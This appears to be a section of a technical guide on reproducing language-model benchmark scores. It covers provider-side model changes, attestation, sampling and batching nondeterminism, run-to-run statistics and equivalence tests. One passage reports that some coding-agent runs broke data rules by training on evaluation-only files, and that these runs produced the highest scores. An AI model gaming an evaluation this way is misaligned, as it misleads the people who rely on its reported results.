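Evaluators can check whether a grader has changed by having it re-mark a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. Suppose it first agreed with the human marks on 184 of 200 answers but now agrees on only 160. Since the answers and human marks are the same, the drop must come from the grader rather than the model under test, either through chance or because the provider altered the grader. An open-weight grader that evaluators store and run locally doesn't depend on the provider, though it may mark less accurately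 than the best hosted model.

### Ways to keep or identify the model

An evaluator who stores an open-weight model's files can also publish a digest of them. A second team can then confirm that it has the same weights, even if the original download has disappeared. The second team still needs suitable hardware, which can be expensive for large models.

The 34 suspected changes at hosts suggest that naming an open-weight model is not enough to make a score reproducible if a hosting company runs the model. The team would have to run the files itself or compare the host's outputs with those of a local copy. Open weights also don't help anyone check claims about closed models, which include many of the scores that developers publish.

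For closed models, providers could most directly fix this by keeping old snapshots available. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, which might suit a large company but would probably be too expensive for a student checking one score. Providers could instead reopen old snapshots for short periods or run a submitted benchmark on request, much as MORF ran researchers' programs on data the researchers could not see.

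A provider can re-run a retired model only if it keeps the weights. According to Facchini, Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for as long as the company exists. That makes a later re-run possible in principle, but it does not give outsiders access or preserve the original serving software and filters.

It would be cheaper for providers to disclose changes themselves. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks them to disclose every change to a model or its infrastructure, and to return logprobs where this would not help someone steal the model. Providers could also publish their system prompts, or keep them secret and return a digest of the prompt with each response, so that evaluators could detect changes to a prompt they cannot read.

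A digest of the whole prompt would change every day if the prompt contained the date, so providers would need separate digests for the fixed text and the parts that vary. People could also discover a short secret prompt by guessing its text and comparing digests. When the provider's report is the only evidence for a digest, users have to trust the provider to report it correctly.

Attested execution would provide stronger evidence. The provider runs the model inside a protected area of the hardware, which measures the weights and serving configuration at startup. The hardware then certifies a key that signs the model's responses. A second team can check the signatures to see whether the same configuration produced both sets of responses, without receiving the weights. If the provider changes any measured part, the attestation changes too.

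Ristea and Mavroudis consider attestation suitable for regulation because it can expose changes that a provider has tried to hide. But it works only if the provider takes part, sets the system up honestly and does not control the whole attestation process. Running large commercial models this way would also require hardware support and a key-management system, which they say does not yet exist for AI services.

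A mathematical proof can show that a particular model produced an output, without revealing the model's weights, but proofs are slow to generate. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Using it would be impractical for a FixBench run, which has up to 100 model calls in each of 1,500 trials.

Another drawback of attestation is that it would reveal small changes to the serving software that don't affect the results, and a second team would still have to run the benchmark to find out whether they mattered. If the provider had retired the model, the signed responses would prove which configuration had produced the original score, but the team could not generate new responses.

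## Why the same configuration gives different outputs

Suppose Model M's provider keeps the weights, servers, filters and hidden instructions the same between two FixBench runs, and the second team follows the run record exactly. The second team's transcripts will still differ from the first team's, probably within the first few dozen words. Some of this variation is intended, because the record specifies a temperature of 1. The rest comes from how servers do arithmetic and remains even at a temperature of 0.

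### Temperature and seeds

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it calculates a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, with higher logits for likelier tokens. A formula then turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has the logit y_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

```
exp(y_i / T)  /  [ exp(y_1 / T) + exp(y_2 / T) + ... + exp(y_N / T) ]
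```

where N is the size of the vocabulary and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x.

Suppose an agent has just written "Let me", and the next token can only be "search", "check" or "look", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of "search" is therefore 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%.

| Temperature | "search" | "check" | "look" |
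|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest logit. This is called greedy sampling.

At any higher temperature, the software in effect draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.665 gives "search", a number between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "check", and anything higher gives "look". The random numbers come from a procedure that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same *seed*.

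A seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. If the draw is 0.66515 and a change in the probabilities moves the boundary between "search" and "check" from 0.6652 to 0.6651, the agent writes "check" instead of "search" with the same seed. The seed also doesn't affect what an agent's tools return.

Hosted models offer at best a weak version of this control. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page (May 2026) marks the seed setting as deprecated and promises only a "best effort" to repeat outputs. Even when the seed, settings and backend fingerprint all match, OpenAI expects outputs to be only "mostly" identical. Microsoft warns that requests with a higher limit on output length generally give less repeatable answers, with or without a seed.

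A seed in a run record may also have had no effect. For *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran several coding agents 52 times each on the same machine learning task and gave every run a seed number. They explain that the number was only a label and that the code never used it. A record should therefore include where the harness sent the seed, if anywhere.

Other recent models besides Claude Fable 5.1 lack a temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit it from requests to the newer models. According to LiteLLM, whose software forwards requests to many providers, GPT-6 Astra accepts no temperature while its reasoning is on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning levels from low to max, with no option to switch reasoning off. Evaluators of these models therefore cannot request greedy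 sampling by setting the temperature to 0, as is usually advised.

### Ten runs at temperature 0

Where evaluators can set the temperature to 0, the model should in theory give the same answer every time. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested this on five hosted models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as European history, accounting and college mathematics. Each model answered every set ten times with worked examples in the prompt and ten times without. The temperature was 0, and the seed and inputs stayed the same across each group of ten runs.

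Accuracy varied by up to 15% between the best and worst of the ten runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on every task.

Variation depended heavily on the task. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times to 99.6% of questions about whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. On college mathematics, it did so for only 50% of the questions. It answered 88% of the mathematics questions correctly at least once, but only 44% correctly all ten times, and its median score was 69%. The wording varied even more than the answers, and none of the 100 mathematics questions got ten identical responses.

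The abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70% between "best possible" and "worst possible" performance. That figure comes from picking the best or worst of the ten answers to each question separately, and no two real runs were that far apart.

Some of the variation in accuracy may come from the grader. Atil and colleagues extracted the answers with a program that relied on many fixed patterns, so it could have marked a correct answer wrong if the format was unexpected. The models they tested are also old, but the problem persists. In *EnvPilot* (2026), an agent built on a version of DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0 solved 84, 78 and 87 of the same 112 software set-up tasks in three trials, although network delays may have contributed to the differences.

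Atil and colleagues could only speculate about why the outputs varied in the ten-run study, because they accessed the models through APIs. But when they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs, without the usual techniques for speeding it up, its outputs were the same every time. The variation therefore probably came from how hosting companies ran the models.

### Rounding and the order of addition

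Computers store most non-whole numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. The computer rounds the result of each addition to fit.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different sums for 1230, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts from the left, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, the exact sum, which it rounds to 1240.

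Real computers usually keep more digits, but the same thing happens. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in Python. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In another test, eight numbers were added in 10,000 random orders, which gave 102 different results, although their true sum is zero.

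A language model calculates each of the many numbers that lead to a logit by adding thousands of products. Adding them in a different order usually changes the logits only slightly, which does not matter if one token is far ahead. But suppose "search" has a logit of 14.2503 and "check" has 14.2501. If a different order lowers the first by 0.0003, "check" is now ahead, and greedy sampling picks it. The model then calculates every later token from a text that contains "check", so the two answers can differ more and more.

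### Other people's requests

Thinking Machines argues that the timing of GPU cores is usually not why a server running a language model adds the same numbers in a different order. The common explanation is that a GPU splits a sum among many cores and adds their results in whatever order they finish, but the operations that a model needs to produce text rarely depend on which core finishes first. When the company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical down to the last bit.

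The article instead traces the problem to *batching*. A server processes requests from several users at once to use its GPUs efficiently, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. Suppose each request requires a sum of 100 numbers. With a large batch, the server can give each core a whole sum to add from beginning to end. With a small batch, this would leave most cores idle, so the software may split each sum into five groups of 20, give each group to a different core and then combine the five results. This changes the order of addition, which can change the answer.

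The server would give the same results for exactly the same batch. But an API user sees only their own request and has no control over the others in the batch, so the output appears to vary at random.

Besides batch size, caching may affect the output. Servers often store their calculations for the start of a prompt so that they can reuse them, and the order of addition may then depend on how much of the prompt is already stored. Agents could be particularly exposed to this, because each step sends the model a long history, most of which it has already processed. Leshin and colleagues note that the different machines behind one endpoint can also calculate slightly different probabilities.

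Thinking Machines measured the combined effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Both are true, so they would get the same score on a factual benchmark.

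### Batch-invariant software

The article's solution is to make every calculation *batch-invariant*, meaning that the order of addition for one request never depends on the other requests in the batch. Three kinds of operation in the model need changing because they add up many numbers: normalisation (which rescales numbers between layers), matrix multiplication, and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens).

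For normalisation and matrix multiplication, the software can use one fixed method for all batch sizes, even when another would be faster. Attention is harder because the text keeps getting longer, and doing each sum on a single core would be too slow. The usual method is to split the tokens into as many groups as will keep the GPU busy, such as four groups of 250 for a text of 1,000 tokens. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the groups instead, so the same text is always split into three groups of 256 and one of 232, however many requests are in the batch.

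With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The new matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than the standard version, though. In a full-system test, a smaller Qwen model on one GPU took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with the default software. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after improvements to attention, still about 60% longer than the default. Thinking Machines had put little effort into speed, and later software has reduced the slowdown. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that two such systems, SGLang and a deterministic version of vLLM, were still noticeably slower than normal.

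vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, now has a batch-invariant mode that users switch on with one setting, `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. An earlier version of its documentation limited the mode to NVIDIA's H- and B-series GPUs. By November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page also covered older NVIDIA GPUs and some hardware from AMD and Intel. Its list of tested models includes DeepSeek-R1, both sizes of gpt-oss and many versions of Qwen and Llama. The mode is still in beta, and it does not yet work for every model that is split across several GPUs.

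The mode also works at higher temperatures. The examples on the page use a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42. Since the probabilities no longer vary, the same random draws pick the same tokens, so an evaluator can use the sampling settings that suit the model and still get repeatable outputs.

The mode is worth testing before anyone relies on it. In *Batch-invariance*, a preliminary report for a university seminar, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's first batch-invariant code on several small models. None was batch-invariant on their machines, although they did not test the model that vLLM's developers had used. The code has changed a lot since then. An evaluator can check a particular set-up by sending some prompts alone, sending them again among many others, and comparing the outputs.

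Batch invariance also does not make outputs match across different machines. Thinking Machines notes that a calculation that is repeatable on one GPU may give a different result on another GPU or with another version of the software. The run record therefore needs to include the GPU type, the software version and the number of GPUs that shared the model.

Only whoever runs the model can switch the mode on. Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can already do this. The FixBench team cannot do it for Model M, because the batches are on the provider's servers. A provider could offer repeatable outputs as an option and charge more for the slower service. Outsiders could then repeat a run without access to the model's weights, for as long as the provider kept the same hardware and software available.

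### How one token changes an agent's run

A different token in a multiple-choice answer often leaves the final letter unchanged. An agent's words also determine its actions, and the model then reads the results of those actions.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied this with 60,000 attempts at the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses, each at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers suggest, and ran all 500 tasks ten times in every configuration. They compared pairs of attempts at the same task to find the first token that differed.

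In a simple harness called nano-agent, repeated attempts by the model DeepSWE-preview typically diverged at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the point of divergence moved from the 9th token to the 32nd. Temperature 0 delayed divergence by a sentence or two, in attempts that often ran to thousands of tokens.

One pair of attempts shows what can follow. The task was to change Django, a library for building websites, so that programmers could loop directly over the pages of a long list. Qwen3-32B ran at temperature 0, and its reasoning was identical in both attempts for 93 tokens:

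1. At the 94th token, the first attempt continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class", the part of Django that splits lists into pages. The second continued with a plan to "check the Django source code".
2. The first attempt then guessed which file contained the class and searched only that file. The second searched the whole folder.
3. The two searches returned different text, so from this point the model was working from different information as well as different wording.
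4. The first attempt had guessed the right file but put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the tests failed. The second looked at the surrounding code more carefully, found the right place and passed.

One word is too simple an explanation for the failure, because each attempt later included many more near-ties. A single pair also cannot show that searching one file is usually the worse choice, and the researchers chose this pair as an illustration.

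Many attempts whose transcripts diverge early still get the same mark. For the model Devstral-2 in the same harness, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that five attempts would all succeed on 49.1% of tasks and that at least one would succeed on 76.2%, which leaves 23.8% on which all five would fail. All five marks would therefore agree on about 73% of tasks, even though the transcripts almost always differ. The same calculation gives about 63% for DeepSWE-preview in the other harness. Benchmark scores are much more stable than transcripts, but the tasks on which marks differ are enough to move a score by a few percentage points from run to run.

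Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point at temperatures of both 1 and 0, but its average score fell 11 points, from 31.4% at 1 to 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures, so the effect on the average score depends on the model.

### Repeating a run exactly

None of this affects re-scoring, because the outputs are already in the archive. The coding-agent experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka shows how large the difference between re-scoring and re-running can be. Each agent wrote a program to predict flight delays, which the researchers scored by AUC. When they trained and scored some of the saved programs again, the AUCs matched to within about 0.0002. New runs of the same agent typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, around 50 times as much.

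Evaluators can re-run a benchmark exactly on hardware they control. They would have to store the number of GPUs, the batch-invariant setting and the seed for every request, as well as the details that any record of an open-weight model needs.

Reproducing an agent's run also requires the same tool outputs, because they become part of the model's input. A test report that ends with "finished in 0.43 seconds" will probably end with a different number next time, and temporary file names, dates and the order of search results can also vary. The second team can avoid this by having the harness return the stored tool outputs for as long as the agent makes the same calls. If a call differs from the stored one, the harness can stop at that point, so the team knows where to look for the cause.

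An exact repeat is strong evidence that the record is complete and that the outputs came from that model. But it doesn't show what the model usually scores, because a seed that happened to give a high score will give the same high score every time. An evaluator who wants both kinds of evidence has to run the benchmark with several seeds and archive each run in a form that others can repeat.

For a hosted model, the same configuration can produce a range of scores, some more likely than others, and 63.2% was one draw from that range. Adding fields to the record would not let a second team predict which score it will get. The first team can describe the range by running the benchmark more than once and publishing every score, including the low ones. The second team can then compare its result with all of those scores instead of with 63.2% alone.

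## How close a second run must come

Before comparing a second FixBench run with the first, the teams need to decide how large a difference they can accept. One practical rule is to call the score reproduced if the evidence shows that the two teams' average scores differ by less than a stated margin, such as 3 percentage points. To apply this rule, the teams need to know how much two runs can differ by chance. The formula that evaluators often use for error bars estimates this incorrectly.

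### Luck in the tasks and luck in the attempts

Suppose a model attempts each of n tasks once and solves a share p of them. The usual *standard error* of its score is

```
sqrt( p(1 - p) / n )
```

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically change if the model were tested on the same number of new tasks from that pool. Part of the change would come from drawing easier or harder tasks, and part from chance in the individual attempts.

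A re-run uses the same tasks as the original. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy ones, both scores benefit equally, so only luck in the attempts can make the scores differ. Let p_i be the model's chance of solving task i. The mark for that task is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p_i(1 − p_i). If the trials are independent, these variances add up, and the *run-to-run deviation* of the score is

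```
sqrt( p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2) + ... + p_n(1 - p_n) ) / n
```

A task adds nothing to this sum if the model always or never solves it, and adds the maximum of 0.25 if the model solves it half the time.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from luck in the attempts, from data noise, which comes from luck in the choice of tasks. Someone who cares only about a specific set of questions needs to measure only prediction noise. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) similarly separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and finds that the usual standard error is too wide for the fixed benchmark. The usual standard error is still the better guide for a customer who wants to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind.

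Suppose a model always solves 300 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 100 half the time. Its average score is 70%, and the standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 500, or about 2.05 points. The run-to-run deviation is smaller because only the 100 uncertain tasks vary between runs. Each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so together they have a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5 tasks, or 1.0 point.

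Chance affects both scores, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score, or 1.41 points. About 95% of differences should fall within 1.96 of these standard deviations, or about 2.8 points. A team that used the standard error instead would set the limit at 5.7 points. It would accept a re-run that scored 5 points lower, although an unchanged model would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 2,000 pairs of runs.

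An evaluator needs several attempts at each task to estimate the run-to-run deviation, because models with the same score can vary by different amounts. A model that solved 350 tasks every time and never solved the other 150 would score 70% with no variation. A model with a 70% chance of solving each task would have a run-to-run deviation of 2.05 points, the same as the standard error.

### Estimating the variation from repeated attempts

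If a model passes a task c times in K attempts, an unbiased estimate of p_i(1 − p_i) is c(K − c) / (K(K − 1)). With three attempts, the estimate is 1/3 if the model passes once or twice, and 0 if it passes every time or never.

Suppose 90 of FixBench's 500 tasks had mixed results. The task variances then sum to 30. Because the 63.2% score averages three attempts per task, its variance is a third of what it would be with one, and the run-to-run standard deviation is sqrt(30/3)/500, or 0.63 points. Two such runs should usually differ by less than 1.8 points. If the second team scores 55%, it can rule out ordinary luck and look for a change in the model or how it is served.

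A simpler method is to run the whole benchmark several times and take the standard deviation of the scores, but this ignores the marks on individual questions. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-question benchmark on which every answer was a coin flip. The estimate based on the five scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual marks, so its typical error was about 22 times as large.

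Both methods can miss variation that affects many trials at once. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a study of how well models read diagrams, found that identical requests gave different results on different days. Outcomes changed for 78 of 534 pairs of grid diagrams, 53 in one direction and 25 in the other, an imbalance that chance would rarely produce. Repeat runs within an hour may therefore understate how much a run a month later will differ. The original team can capture some of this variation by spreading its runs over several days.

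### Ten runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 configurations ten times. The gap between a configuration's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The table gives four examples, with the usual standard error calculated from each average.

| Model and harness | Temperature | Average score | Lowest and highest | Run-to-run deviation | Usual standard error |
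|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1 | 31.4% | 28.8%, 32.4% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2%, 21.4% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4%, 26.4% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8%, 25.2% | 1.8 | 1.9 |

In all 12 configurations, scores varied less between runs than the standard error would suggest, in some cases less than half as much. But the median run-to-run deviation was still 1.5 points, which means two single runs of the same agent can differ by 4 points. Developers sometimes announce improvements of 2 or 3 points based on one run each, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

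Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs an evaluator needs to detect a real difference between two agents:

```
runs of each agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (run-to-run deviation / difference)²
```

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At the median deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 9 runs of each agent. Detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs are 18,000 trials per agent. The most stable configuration would need 8 runs to detect a 1-point gain, and the least stable would need 51.

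### Fifty-two runs on one task

On a benchmark with 500 tasks, good luck on some tasks partly cancels bad luck on others. The flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka shows how much results vary without this averaging. In all 584 runs, the agent had to improve the same starting program, and the final test used a million flights it had never seen.

The experiment had three stages. The first had 116 runs and tested six agents on a range of open-weight models, mostly three times each. The second paired three of the agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. The third ran the same three agents 52 times each on GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same family as GLM-5.3 Flash.

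In the second stage, the average scores of the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456. This spread of 0.0095 is smaller than the typical deviation of 0.0107 between runs of a single pairing. If someone compared two pairings on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one would score higher 28% to 44% of the time.

Two runs of the same pairing differed by at least 0.0285 in one of every ten comparisons. The agents usually improved on their starting program by about that much, so a second team could follow the record exactly and still get a much smaller or larger improvement than the original.

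Ten of the 312 runs in this stage broke the task's data rules, for example by training on a file that was only for evaluation. The seven highest-scoring runs were among them. The figure of 0.0107 excludes these ten runs, and including them raises it to 0.0133. A second team needs to know which runs the first team excluded, and why, before it can compare the averages or the variation.

The planned switch to GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.0091, with a 95% interval from 0.0066 to 0.0115. The gain was 7.1 times its standard error, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance. But it was smaller than the deviation between single runs, and if each model were run only once, the smaller model would score higher 28% of the time. The gain also varied by agent, from 0.0055 with OpenCode to 0.0152 with pi.

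The two models were run on consecutive days through a hosted service, so a change in the service could have contributed. In the first stage, the two models' runs overlapped in time and, though far fewer, showed a gain of 0.0075, which makes that explanation less likely.

| Comparison | Difference in AUC | Runs needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst agent on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
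| Best and worst agent on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

These numbers are correct only if the true differences equal the observed ones. The researchers also picked the widest gap between agents after seeing the results, which makes the last two numbers optimistic.

The number of runs needed also depends on the test data. All the flights in the main test were from 2006, the same year as the data the agents used to check their work. On flights from 2007, the same programs kept only a third of their improvement. GLM-5.3's advantage fell to 0.0027, which would take about 82 runs of each model to detect.

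### Why a non-significant difference is not agreement

Finding no statistically significant difference between a re-run and the original does not show that the score was reproduced, because the less data a team collects, the less likely it is to detect a difference. Suppose a second team picks 20 of the 500 tasks in the earlier example at random and solves 11. Its score is 55%, with a 95% interval from about 33% to 77%. The original 70% is inside that interval, so the difference is not significant, but the same would be true of an original score of 40%.

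*Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) re-examined 15 effects from a large project that repeated cancer biology experiments. The original studies had treated these effects as absent. The project counted a replication as successful if neither study found a significant effect, and 11 of the 15 passed. When Pawel and colleagues tested whether both studies had ruled out effects above a generous margin, only 4 passed and the other 11 were inconclusive.

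They used an *equivalence test*, which assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin until the data rule that out, instead of assuming no difference until the data show one, as an ordinary test does. It consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below minus the margin, and both must succeed. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, this amounts to calculating a 90% interval for the difference and checking whether all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

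The table applies this to the 500-task example, with a margin of 3 points and a run-to-run deviation of 1.0 point. A negative difference means the re-runs scored lower.

| Runs by each team | Difference in average score | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −3.3 to +1.3 | Inconclusive |
| 4 | −1.0 | −2.2 to +0.2 | Agreement within 3 points |
| 16 | −1.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Agreement within 3 points, with a small real difference |
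| 4 | −2.5 | −3.7 to −1.3 | A real difference that may exceed 3 points |
| 4 | −5.0 | −6.2 to −3.8 | A difference of more than 3 points |

A 1-point difference between two single runs is well inside the 2.8-point limit, so chance could easily explain it. But it does not establish agreement, because a true difference of just over 3 points could also produce a 1-point gap.

The number of runs the original team publishes limits what later runs can establish. If the true difference is zero, two runs by each team give a better than 80% chance of showing agreement within 3 points. If the original team published only one run, the second team needs 20 for the same chance. At the 1.5-point deviation typical of SWE-bench Verified, five runs by each team are enough. With a single original run, even unlimited re-runs would show agreement only about 28% of the time, because they cannot reduce the random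 error in the original score.

### Choosing the margin

Tomek and colleagues recommend basing the margin on the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and publishing the reasons for it. For a benchmark, that difference depends on how people will use the score. A 3-point margin is too wide if a customer would switch models for a 2-point advantage, but it is probably strict enough if the published claim is that a new model beats an old one by 15 points.

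The second team should set the margin before seeing its results. Otherwise, it can pick one just wide enough to pass. In the cancer biology project, the margin would have had to exceed 2 standard deviations for 11 of the 15 studies to pass, which Pawel and colleagues consider unrealistic. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its margins from its own data, so it rightly reports them only as the size of effect it can rule out and does not declare equivalence. One replication with 33 items could rule out only effects above 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

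Few developers who make such claims state a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original. None gave a numerical margin in advance, and none came with individual results on the relevant tasks, so readers could not run the test themselves.

Singh also provides tables of how many tasks such a test needs. In one comparison of two compression methods, the scores were only 0.58 points apart, but the models got different results on 17.7% of the questions. For a margin of 2 points, Singh's formula gives 2,730 questions, while the experiment used 1,000. Even the formula's figure is somewhat too low. If the true difference is zero, 2,730 questions give about a 60% chance of showing equivalence, and reaching the stated 80% would take nearly 3,800. A team repeating a 500-task benchmark cannot add tasks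 without changing the benchmark, so it has to add runs.

### The data these calculations need

Two runs with equal scores may have solved different tasks. Singh found 145 cases in which a compressed model and its original had exactly the same accuracy, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right.

Some task results normally change in a re-run. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web development tasks, ran the same model twice at temperature 0, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), six tasks went from pass to fail and nine from fail to pass when a baseline was repeated, so 15 of 100 results changed, although the score rose only from 88% to 91%.

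When the same set-up is run twice, with one attempt per task, the two scores can differ by chance. The standard deviation of that difference is roughly the square root of the number of tasks whose result changed, divided by the total number of tasks. For the 100-task baseline this is 3.9 percentage points, so a 3-point rise could easily be due to chance.

Knowing which tasks' results changed can be even more informative. In the 500-task example, about 50 results should differ between two runs, all of them among the 100 tasks that the model solves half the time. Suppose a re-run also scores 70% but fails 30 tasks that the model had solved in every one of ten earlier runs. Something in the set-up has almost certainly changed, even though the scores match.

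All of this requires the archive to link each mark to its task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 problems under each of its conditions but had not linked them across conditions, so it had to test for equivalence with only three run averages per condition. It describes its main equivalence claim as suggestive. Comparing the conditions problem by problem would have required no further model calls.

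| Data for each trial | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Task identifier and mark | Estimating the run-to-run deviation from repeated attempts, and finding which tasks changed |
| Run and attempt number | Calculating the score of each run and the spread between runs |
| Status, restarts and any reason for exclusion | Repeating the comparison with crashed or rule-breaking trials left in or taken out |
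| Start and end time | Checking whether results shifted between days or partway through a run |

Five FixBench runs with one attempt per task would produce a table of 2,500 rows, which would take up less than a megabyte. The archive should include every completed run, because leaving out the low scores would raise the average and make the variation look smaller than it is.

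## What happened when published results were run again

Nobody outside the original team can rerun most published studies of language models. Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun software engineering studies that used language models to translate programs, summarise code or find security flaws. They began with 85 papers and managed to run the experiments from five, none of which reproduced completely.

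### From 85 papers to five

The team took papers from the 2024 editions of two leading conferences, ICSE and ASE. It included all 78 ICSE papers that ran experiments with language models and seven ASE papers that had earned an ACM badge for their code and data. Of these 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those 69 seemed at first to come with complete files that would run, and closer checks reduced that number to five.

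Of the 85 papers, 35 offered no code or data, and another 15 offered too little to attempt a rerun. Eight identified their model only as "ChatGPT" or an "LLM". Fifty gave their prompts, but only 29 gave the temperature.

Software engineering papers outside these two conferences have similar gaps. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) checked 640 papers for signs of poor reproducibility and found at least one in 86.7% of them. About a third had problems with running the code, and about a third had version problems, such as unspecified libraries or models.

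For each of the five remaining studies, Angermeir and colleagues built a container, filled in missing library versions and had a second team member review the changes. They did not ask the original authors for help, to keep the test independent. They ran each study 30 times or until the cost reached $500. Only the code-translation study reached that limit, after 15 runs at about $30 each.

They used these runs to estimate an interval that should contain 95% of single-run results, then checked whether the published value fell inside it. Even if nothing had changed, about one published value in 20 would fall outside by chance.

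### Five studies, run up to 30 times

| Task | Runs | Example of a published value | 95% interval from the re-runs | Published values inside their intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating programs | 15 | 79.9% of translations from Python worked | 45.6–55.3% | Neither of 2 |
| Summarising code | 30 | Score of 19.99 for PHP | 16.6–17.0 | None |
| Writing search patterns | 30 | 11.8% equivalent to the reference pattern | 7.5–9.2% | 5 of 26 |
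| Finding security flaws | 30 | 75.2% precision | 53.1–81.5% | About two thirds |
| Parsing logs | 30 | Score of 0.881 for Mac logs | 0.896–0.902 | 25 of 32 |

Angermeir and colleagues count the last two studies as partly reproducible and the first three as not reproducible.

The code-translation result fell furthest. For translations from Go, the published success rate was 85.5%, and the new interval was 50.1% to 54.5%. The original paper named its model only as GPT-4, so the team chose the snapshot `gpt-4-0613`. The paper also provided no ready-made environment for running programs in all five languages, so the team built one. Either choice could have contributed to the drop of about 30 points. Re-scoring the original translations in the new container, if they survive, would help to separate the two explanations. If about 80% of them still worked, the environment would be an unlikely cause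 and the model a more likely one.

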